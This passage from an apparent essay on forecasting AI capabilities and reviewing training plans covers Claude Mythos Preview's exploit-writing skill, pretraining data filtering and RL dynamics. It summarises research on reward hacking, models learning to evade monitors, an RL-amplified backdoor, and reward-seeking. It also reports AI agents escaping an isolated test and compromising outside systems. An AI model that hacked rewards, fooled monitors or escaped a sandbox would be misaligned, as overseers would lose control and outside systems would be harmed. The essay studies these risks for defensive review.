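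Du and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score on the two examination tests with continuous ones, such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice, but the flat stretch remained. The multiple-choice format cannot explain it, because the reading-comprehension test used a similar format and improved from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the tests differ in difficulty, and they redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pretraining loss and present at lower loss.

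This is good evidence that grading does not account for every jump. It does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues in general, because their argument about metrics is strongest for long answers such as worked mathematics, and the continuous scores were for exam questions with a few fixed options. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. A developer could use it to anticipate the same abilities in another run on the same data, but only after training models past the threshold to find it.

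### Smooth curves and unforeseen abilities

Schaeffer's argument seems to support early review. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, a developer could measure it in small models, extend the curve and predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. Researchers have developed ways of forecasting test scores along these lines, but these methods require more than a smooth curve.

Someone must think of an ability and write a test for it, with correct answers, before anyone can measure the probability a model assigns to those answers. This is easy for exam questions, but many different programs would successfully attack a web browser, and nobody has written most of them, so there is no list of correct tokens to score.

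The relative error in the forecast also grows with the length of the task. Suppose a developer expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and is right to within 0.02. The ten-token score will then lie between 48% and 74%, which is a usable forecast. On the hundred-token task, the range is 0.07% to 4.8%, a factor of nearly seventy. The formula is only approximate, because real errors are not independent and a model that can check its work may recover from some of them.

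Pretraining loss, the smooth curve that developers know best, is an average over all the training text. A small fall in that average could come from slightly better prediction everywhere or from a large improvement on a small part of the text. Du and colleagues note that loss varies between documents, and that for material unlike anything in the training text it may depend on other factors, such as model size. After OpenAI published the losses of its successive models, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post quoted by the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

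Finally, changing the metric does not change what an attacker can do. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way into a bank's computers may receive a good partial score, but the bank's money is safe until a model can go the rest of the way. For dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, even if a finer score is better for prediction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, for the first time, published a full report on a new model without putting the model on general sale. It withheld the model mainly because of its skill at attacking software. According to the System Card, early signs during training had suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting its own staff use an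 early version widely from 24 February. The company reports the leap in cyber abilities as a finding from its later testing.

The skill has two parts. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program. The second is developing an exploit that uses the flaw to take control, which Dullien describes as programming the weird machine that the flaw exposes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The model chained twenty fragments of the system's own code, spread them over several network messages, and gained complete control of the machine without logging in.

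Carlini and colleagues put a copy of the target program on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported what it found. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The thousand runs that produced this finding cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

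Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws but very poor at exploiting them. It found a number of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit them. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more cases.

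The System Card describes a formal version of the Firefox test that ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a successful attack. Almost every success in that test used the same two flaws, so the number of successes reflects how reliably a model exploits flaws more than how many it can exploit. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

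According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for Mythos Preview when it came out. On ExploitGym, a harder, later benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities that have since been repaired, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench, the other new academic benchmark, divides an attack on Chrome's code engine into sixteen intermediate achievements, and so comes close to the finer kind of score that Schaeffer's argument requires. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and some later models could make progress inside the engine's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard software,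 though one did on two flaws with a proprietary harness. A developer who had this scale in February would have seen that Opus 4.6 was already partway up it. I doubt that this would have been enough to predict the next model's position, because Cheng and colleagues describe the escape from the sandbox as another cliff.

### How large the jump was

Most of these numbers come from the company that made the model, and critics accused it of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one score and drew a trend line through AI models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

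Some of the disagreement arose because people were judging different versions. Several testers had used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up, though the field was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI thinks it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers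 had already examined with other AI tools.

Someone who extended the trend line would have expected this skill in about November 2026, seven months after it appeared in April. Seven months is a large lead in this field but a short time by the standards of most regulation. The arrival of AI systems that could write serious exploits was therefore foreseeable in broad terms, but the trend could not be used to predict the date or the particular model.

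### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They say the capabilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

Sceptics suspect a more ordinary cause. They think Anthropic trained for these capabilities directly, using reinforcement learning (RL) on security tasks. Security suits this method because there is a nearly endless supply of open-source programs to practise on, and a computer can check whether an attack has worked. Carlini and colleagues chose to concentrate on memory errors partly because a standard tool separates real ones from imaginary ones perfectly. In a job advertisement that predates the model's release, Anthropic sought an engineer for a "Cybersecurity RL team"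 to improve its models at secure coding, repairing vulnerabilities and other defensive work. A copy on another jobs site lists duties that include designing training environments and delivering that work into production training runs. The advertisement shows that Anthropic had such a team or was building one, but not what went into Mythos Preview.

The sceptics also argue that the model improved unevenly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted by thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, pointed out that Mythos Preview was no better at biology than its predecessor and called it "tuned to particular things". DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists scores that can be read this way. The model scored 94.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 94.3% for the best competitor. It scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

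The uneven profile is weak evidence, because both explanations predict a spike in exploits. A score of 94% leaves little room for improvement, so the science test could not have shown a large gain. The model also did far better at searching very long documents (80%, against 38.7% for Opus 4.6), which has no special connection to security, although Anthropic may have trained for that too. The ten-token arithmetic matters even more here, because an exploit is a long chain of steps, most of which have to work. If an attack needed twenty steps to work, a model that got each one right 80% of the time would succeed in about 1% of attempts, and a model at 95% would succeed in 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that a moderate general gain in reliability can produce a very large rise in successful exploits.

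A comparison with the model's general progress slightly favours the view that Anthropic did not aim its training at attacks in particular. On the company's own index of general ability, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, depending on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model made six to nine months of ordinary progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. That puts it about four to seven months ahead of the general trend, and Epoch AI puts it seven months ahead on exploits. One might expect training aimed at attacks to produce a wider gap between the two. However, the indices differ, the uncertainties are large, and the lower estimate comes from reading points off a graph.

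A possibility between the two accounts fits the public record better than either extreme. Anthropic has said that for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small team worked on finding and patching vulnerabilities and deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If the company took the same approach with Mythos Preview, it could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, even though the model had practised much of what an exploit writer needs to know. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which goes further than what Carlini and colleagues say in Anthropic's statement.

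### What each account means for early review

If the model's ability to write exploits came from general improvement, a reviewer with the complete training plan would have found nothing about attacks to remove. The plan would have described a model meant to be better at programming, reasoning and working alone for long periods, all of which customers want. A reviewer could have warned that models that program better also tend to be better at breaking into software, but that warning would have applied equally to Opus 4.6, which could barely write an exploit. To act on the warning, the reviewer would have had to block general progress in coding or allow the run and require tests during training.

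If Anthropic rewarded the model for successful attacks, the post-training plan would have included the training environments, and a reviewer could have asked for their removal or for tighter security around the resulting weights. The ability could then be traced to a decision, much like the flaw in the reset service. Post-training plans would also need review. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so a rule based only on the size of pretraining runs, or on their loss, would miss the decisive step. Other developers might be able to add the same skill to an existing base model, perhaps one whose weights anyone can download, by training it on attacks, at a fraction of the cost of a new model.

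On the intermediate account, the reviewer would have seen the security tasks and probably approved them, because finding and repairing flaws is defensive work and the plan would have excluded advanced exploitation. The reviewer's mistake would have been to assume that the model would not learn advanced exploitation if the plan excluded it. To test that assumption, the developer would need to train a smaller model on repairs alone and measure whether its exploits improve too. Even then, the effect might not show, because a small model might be too weak at every other step of writing an exploit.

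Public documents do not show which account is right. The System Card says that Anthropic trained the model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and then did "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but it does not list the tasks. A list would show whether any task rewarded a working exploit, but not how much such tasks contributed. To measure that, Anthropic could repeat the post-training on the same base model without the security tasks. If the exploit scores stayed high, general improvement would be the better explanation, and if they fell sharply, the sceptics would be right.

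Anthropic could run a cheaper test on checkpoints it may already have. If exploit scores rose in step with scores on ordinary programming, that would support the company's account, while a sharp rise soon after security tasks entered the training would support direct training. Epoch AI reports a difference between the early checkpoint and the April version, which shows that the ability was still growing late in training. But two checkpoints are not enough to distinguish the explanations, since reinforcement learning on general programming could have produced the same growth. The successor model, Mythos 5, does not help much either, because Anthropic reports that it is only modestly better at cyber tasks, and it combines whatever caused the original jump with later changes. If an outside group trained a smaller model on attacks and succeeded, that would prove that direct training is enough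 to produce the skill, but not that Anthropic had used it. Anthropic has already given outside reviewers confidential details of the research behind the model's general gains, and it could show them the list of post-training tasks on the same terms.

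## What can be decided before training begins

A reviewer cannot determine a model's abilities from its training plan, but can still change a good deal by editing the plan. Some decisions take effect almost exactly as written. If a company decides that no employee acting alone may copy the weights, engineers can build a system that enforces the rule, and an outsider can check that it does. Other decisions only push the model in some direction, and nobody knows how far until training is over.

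| Choice in the plan | What it controls | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which facts the model can learn | Well for rare facts, poorly for general skills and tendencies |
| Architecture | Size, running cost, kinds and length of input | Exactly for these limits, loosely for particular abilities |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards | Which behaviour training strengthens | Direction more than amount; much depends on the starting model |
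| Treatment of written reasoning | Whether people can inspect the steps to an answer | Well for whether the text exists, less well for whether it is accurate |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy or alter the model | As firmly as computer security allows |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can reach and change | As firmly as computer security allows |

The best evidence is about training data, because researchers have trained models that differ only in the text they learned from.

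### Filtering biology out of the training text

A developer who filters data removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns the facts in them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Their full filter had three steps:

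1. A language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, judged the remaining documents and rejected those too close to the subject.

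The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The researchers also tried a cruder filter that skipped the third step and discarded every document with two listed terms. This filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase with richer text. The version with the classifier used the crude filter for the main part and the full filter for the final phase, where the full filter removed 5.0% of the documents.

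They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on a form of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better when they could see all the answers, though still worse than the unfiltered model. Some of that improvement may be guesswork, because choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random choice. The researchers also had to discard many questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

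Filtering did not appear to reduce performance outside biology, on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general exam knowledge. That is encouraging, but the cruder filter removed about a twelfth of all documents, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests might miss some effects.

### Resistance to further training

Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail quickly once someone has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested their filtered models as an attacker would, by training them on the scientific documents that had supplied the list of terms. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. Even further training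 on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

The attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker with those resources could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker would run out of good training material before running out of computing power. The WMDP collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would be harder to assemble. This argument is plausible for an amateur but less so for a government. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the attack's success.

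Supplying the missing facts in the prompt defeated the filter much more easily. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well because they lacked only the facts, not the ability to use them. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

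O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model the right document could have read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for a single abstract, but a weaker one for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine them, which is a large part of what customers now buy. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given can also be useful, because a company that keeps its weights private could train such a model and connect it to a biology database only for users it trusts.

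### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's test was broader and produced a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each document with a classifier and discarded those above a threshold, then trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. Anthropic describes the models' size only as "medium".

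Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The share of above-chance performance that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

so Anthropic reports a reduction of 33%. In other words, the filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model already knew so little that the experiment could not have shown a large drop, which makes it a poor guide to what filtering would do to a bigger one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

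Chen and colleagues' choice of classifier is more instructive for a reviewer. They tried six methods and scored all of them, except a simple search for listed names, on artificial documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale that combines missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller model that they had trained for the task scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried using it to check only what the small model had flagged. When they trained models on the filtered text, they found that this two-step filter had removed no hazardous knowledge, and the score on the dangerous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A reviewer who had only the plan and the classifiers' scores would have had good reason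 to approve the filter.

### What happens at larger scale

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examines whether filtering keeps working as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Besides removing whole documents, they tried replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the document. This idea comes partly from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from a few quotations in English documents. A filter that judges whole documents must either let such fragments through or discard a lot of good text with them.

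They express the result as lost effective compute. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Loss slightly overstates the filter's effect, since the filter acts on it directly, but the token-removal model also scored near chance on medical exams, and its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

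The factor grew with the size of the model, and the scaling-law formula shows why it might. Suppose that the removable part of the loss on medical text falls as C^(−α) without the filter and more slowly, as C^(−β), with it. The unfiltered run that matches a filtered run of size C then has size C^(β/α), and the slowdown is

C / C^(β/α) = C^(1 − β/α)

If β is, for illustration, half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation makes the slowdown ten times larger, but it also raises the filtered model's effective compute in medicine tenfold. The larger filtered model therefore knows more medicine than the smaller one did, even though it is further behind the unfiltered model. A company that wants to keep a model's knowledge of a subject below a fixed level can't conclude from a growing slowdown that the next model will stay below it.

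Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, despite an earlier worry that a model which knows nothing about a subject would be unable to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their largest model is only about a quarter of the size of the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and no larger public replication appears to have come out in 2026. Leading companies have said that they filter hazardous material, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published precisely what it removed or how well that worked.

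### Rare knowledge and general skill

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with generally harmful content filtered out, as part of a wider safety effort. O'Brien and colleagues report that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered models with the same safety training. They suggest that a filter can remove nearly all the documents containing a precise scientific fact because there are few of them, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as being abusive or obliging a criminal from almost any text, since it needs no precise knowledge. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering limits harmful abilities better when it covers a broad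 field of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour.

The ability to find software flaws is hard to filter out for a related reason. If a developer removed published exploits and articles on attacking browsers from the training data, the model would still learn how programs manage memory, what happens when a length check is missing, and how to test a guess by running the code, because these are part of ordinary programming. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, the skill grew out of this kind of general competence. To remove it by filtering, a developer would have to remove so much code that the model could no longer do the work customers pay for.

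Facts are also easier to recover in this field. An agent looking for a flaw has the program in front of it and can find the flaw by reading the code, if it reads well enough. A fact that a biologist lacks may exist only in a few papers or in a laboratory. Filtering might still slow a weaker model, which depends more on recalling known techniques. This would be worth testing by training one model with security text and one without it.

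The boundary between knowledge and skill may also shift. A model that reasons better can work out some missing facts from the ones it has, so a filter that was adequate for biology in one generation of models may be inadequate in the next.

### Architecture and readable reasoning

The architecture sets some limits exactly. For instance, a model without an image input cannot examine a photograph. But the architecture has much less influence on particular abilities. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models of very different sizes had about the same abilities once they reached the same pretraining loss.

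A developer can, however, use the architecture to make part of a model removable. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) adds a set of spare weights before reinforcement learning begins. During training, a monitor looks for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. When the monitor flags an attempt, training adjusts only the spare weights, which the developer deletes at the end. In models of up to 8 billion weights, the deletion reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. This gives design review a little of what it needs, because people can examine and remove the spare weights separately. The method works only for behaviour that somebody thought to monitor and that the monitor catches reasonably often.

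Cloud's comparison case used the monitor's verdict as a penalty in the reward, and the models learned to hack in ways the monitor missed. The same could happen to a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, because training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid it by behaving better or by writing less revealing text.

Reviewers can ask for a list of everything that feeds into the reward and remove anything that scores the reasoning. They can also check that the model will reason in words, because people couldn't read the reasoning of an architecture that passed only internal numbers from one step to the next. Both checks have definite answers before training, but neither guarantees that the written reasoning will be accurate, because a model may reach an answer through steps it doesn't write down.

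### Tasks, rewards and the starting model

A task in reinforcement learning comes with a grader, usually a program or another model, that sets the reward for each attempt. Graders can have the same kinds of flaws as other software. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes, including one in which a model could tamper with its reward and one in which it assessed itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A reviewer can look for such flaws before training begins. If a coding task rewards passing a set of tests and the model can edit the test file, the reviewer can see the flaw in the plan as easily as the one in the password-reset service.

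The effect of a sound task is harder to predict, because it depends on what the model already does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, a simple version is

change in p = k · p · (1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of answers with the trait, r₁ is the average reward of those answers, r₀ is the average reward of the others, and k is the size of the training step. The trait need not cause the higher reward. If the better answers to a set of programming tasks happen to have long comments, training will produce more long comments. Experiments on small language models varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it was correlated with good answers. Traits spread if they were correlated with high reward and declined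 if they were correlated with low reward. A trait that no answer displayed could not become more or less common.

The equation followed the measured curves very well, but partly because it uses rewards measured during the run. A reviewer would have to estimate those rewards, r₁ and r₀, before training. The formula is still a reason to ask whether the starting model has the trait, since a trait can grow only if it is already present, even if rarely.

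*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common. Zhang gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a hidden habit of consulting an outside service that an attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The service always gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than working alone. After reinforcement learning with unaltered tasks and rewards, the rate was between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and between 13% and 30% on new ones. When AI auditors searched for the problem, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

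Nothing in the plan for that stage was wrong. A reviewer who tested the starting model might also have missed the habit. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of answers, there is about a three-in-four chance that 300 trials will miss it. But if each round of training doubles the odds of the behaviour, it will appear in about 50% of answers after ten rounds. A reviewer should therefore ask where the starting model and its fine-tuning data came from, as well as how the model scored. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a related case for studying a model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning.

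### Variety and reward-seeking

The mix of training tasks may itself affect which traits a model develops. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

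Meinke (2026), one of van der Weij's co-authors, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In Meinke's example, a model could cheat on a programming task by writing in the expected answers, but it does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. The model is reward-seeking without hacking anything. Its behaviour is fine for as long as it believes that cheating won't be rewarded, so closing loopholes is not enough.

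In an invented example, a training run has 1,000 updates, and each one makes a successful strategy 1% stronger wherever the model uses it. A specialised habit works in only one environment, so only the updates from that environment strengthen it. A general strategy benefits from all 1,000 updates, but it starts out a thousand times weaker than the habit.

| Number of environments | Growth of each specialised habit | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy relative to each habit at the end |
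|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.14 |
| 4 | 12-fold | 21,000-fold | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | 7.7 |

With four environments, the general strategy overtakes the habits, though the amount of training has not changed. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows the same tendency. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A commenter on *Physics of RL* identified the most important assumption, which is that an update in one environment strengthens the strategy in the others. Without that transfer, the general strategy would lose its advantage.

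If the prediction holds, a reviewer could count the environments in a plan, see how much computation each receives, and judge whether the training would tend to increase or decrease reward-seeking. To estimate the size of the effect, the reviewer would also need to know the strength of reward-seeking in the starting model and the degree of transfer, which are not in the plan. Narrowing the mix of tasks would probably make the model worse at its intended work, since developers vary the tasks to build general skill. A more practical response might be to approve the varied mix and require tests for reward-seeking during the run.

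Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified their framework across several kinds of reinforcement learning, which supports it as a description of how traits spread. To show that a variety of environments produces reward-seeking in a leading model, someone would also have to repeat a large training run with different numbers of environments and the same amount of computation.

So far, the evidence from large models concerns the amount of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run without safety training. Each version had learned from artificial documents that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats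 the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and does not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every run has the same effect. Neither test varied the mix of tasks, so the prediction about variety justifies looking for reward-seeking but does not yet justify rejecting a plan.

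### The system around the model

The computers that train and run a model are ordinary software and hardware, and design review applies to them unchanged. Suppose that a plan has thousands of copies of a model practising programming, each in a container, a walled-off space on a shared machine. The plan also has a server from which the copies can install software, a grader, a store for logs and a store for checkpoints. Reviewers draw the parts, mark the trust boundaries and ask what can go wrong, as they did for the password-reset service. They might find that:

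- The software server fetches packages from the internet, so it is also a way out. The team can fill it in advance and disconnect it.
- The grader runs inside the container, where a copy could read the expected answers or change its score. It belongs on a separate machine.
- Each copy can edit its own log. The log store should accept new entries and refuse changes to old ones.
- One password opens every checkpoint, and the training program holds it permanently. The program needs only a key that adds new checkpoints and expires when the job ends.

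Reviewers don't need to forecast the model's abilities to find these flaws. The plan specifies who may do what, reviewers can examine each part separately, and every flaw comes from a decision the team can change. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles cover all the flaws listed.

Reviewers don't know how strong an attacker to expect, because the threat model now has to include the AI model itself. For a new model, it is prudent to assume an attacker more capable than the last model. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, recounts how in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents left a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. They used a previously unknown vulnerability, crossed into outside systems and compromised computers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reviewers could not have listed that vulnerability at the design stage,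 but they could have assumed that one barrier would fail and asked what stood behind it, who would receive an alert, and how quickly someone could cut the connection.

Protection for the weights has to be ready when the run starts, because the first checkpoints appear long before the model is finished and the developer cannot take back a stolen copy. A reviewer can check the rule about who may copy weights, the separate approvals and the access records on paper, and then test them with simulated attacks, regardless of who has the authority to approve the plan.

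Reviewers have to consider tools and permissions together with the training data, because a tool can give a model information that was filtered out of the data. A model with filtered biology data and unrestricted web search is in much the same position as the models that O'Brien and colleagues supplied with abstracts. Permissions are also easier to revise than training data. A developer that still controls the model can withdraw web search in an afternoon, even after release, but it would have to pretrain again to filter out a subject it overlooked. The data therefore deserves closer review before a run starts, while permissions can begin narrow and widen as test results come in.

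## Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Decisions about data, rewards and permissions influence a model but do not determine how capable it will be. To estimate its capabilities before a large training run, a developer can train smaller models on the same plan, test them and extrapolate from their scores. These forecasts have become fairly accurate for exam questions and short programming problems, but they have been less accurate for hacking tasks, which are closer to what a safety reviewer worries about.

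### From computation to loss to score

The standard method has two stages, because loss is much easier to extrapolate than a test score. The developer goes through five steps:

1. Train several small models with the data mixture and architecture of the planned run, each with more computation than the last.
2. Measure each model's pretraining loss and fit a scaling law that relates loss to computation.
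3. Give each model the test and fit a second curve that relates score to loss. This curve is usually S-shaped, since scores start near chance and level off near the top.
4. Put the planned run's computation into the first formula to get a loss, then put that loss into the second to get a score.
5. Attach an error range. One way is to refit the curves thousands of times on random resamples of the measurements and see how widely the forecasts spread. Another is backtesting, in which the developer hides the largest models already trained, forecasts their scores from the rest and records the misses.

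In an invented example, C0 is the computation of the smallest run, and the two fitted formulas are

L = 1.7 + (C/C0)^(−0.1)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(10·(L − 2.2)))

| Computation | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 2.70 | 0.7% |
| 10·C0 | 2.49 | 5% |
| 100·C0 | 2.33 | 21% |
| 1,000·C0 | 2.20 | 50% |

The developer has trained only the first two models and plans a run of 1,000·C0, for which the forecast score is about 50%. If the loss turns out to be 2.25 instead of 2.20, the score will be 38%, and if it is 2.15, the score will be 62%. An error of 0.05 is a tenth of the 0.50 that more training can remove from the loss of 2.20. To change the loss by 0.05, the developer would have to change the computation by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

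The second curve is even less reliable, because it depends on a handful of correct answers. On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model should get one or two right and the next about ten. An S-curve of this kind through the two scores predicts 60% for the planned run if the smallest model gets one right, and 36% if it gets two right. If it gets none right, no curve of this shape passes through both scores. The developer can ask more questions or let the model try each one many times, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as successes become rarer. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts to produce ten successes.

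### Direct and observational forecasts

A developer can also skip the loss and fit the score to computation directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, and A and α are constants for each test. This leaves one curve to get wrong instead of two. But if the developer in the example fits it to the scores of the two small models, the forecast for the planned run is 34%, not 50%. Both methods reproduce the small models' scores exactly, so the developer cannot use those scores to choose between them.

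Fitting a scaling curve usually means training many models, which few organisations can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that others had already published. They collected standard test scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying quantities that explained most of the differences. One quantity, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the main quantity rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but the same amount of computation produced higher values in some families than in others.

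Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves relating these quantities to scores on harder tasks, using 47 weaker models to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. The forecasts held up on several tasks that researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The method also predicted GPT-4's average score on two sets of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models.

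A reviewer of a planned training run would have trouble using this method, because it starts from a model's ordinary test scores and the planned model has none. The developer could estimate them from earlier models in the same family, but the estimate would fail if the new training run used computation more efficiently. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not apply directly to pretraining.

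### Bringing out an ability early

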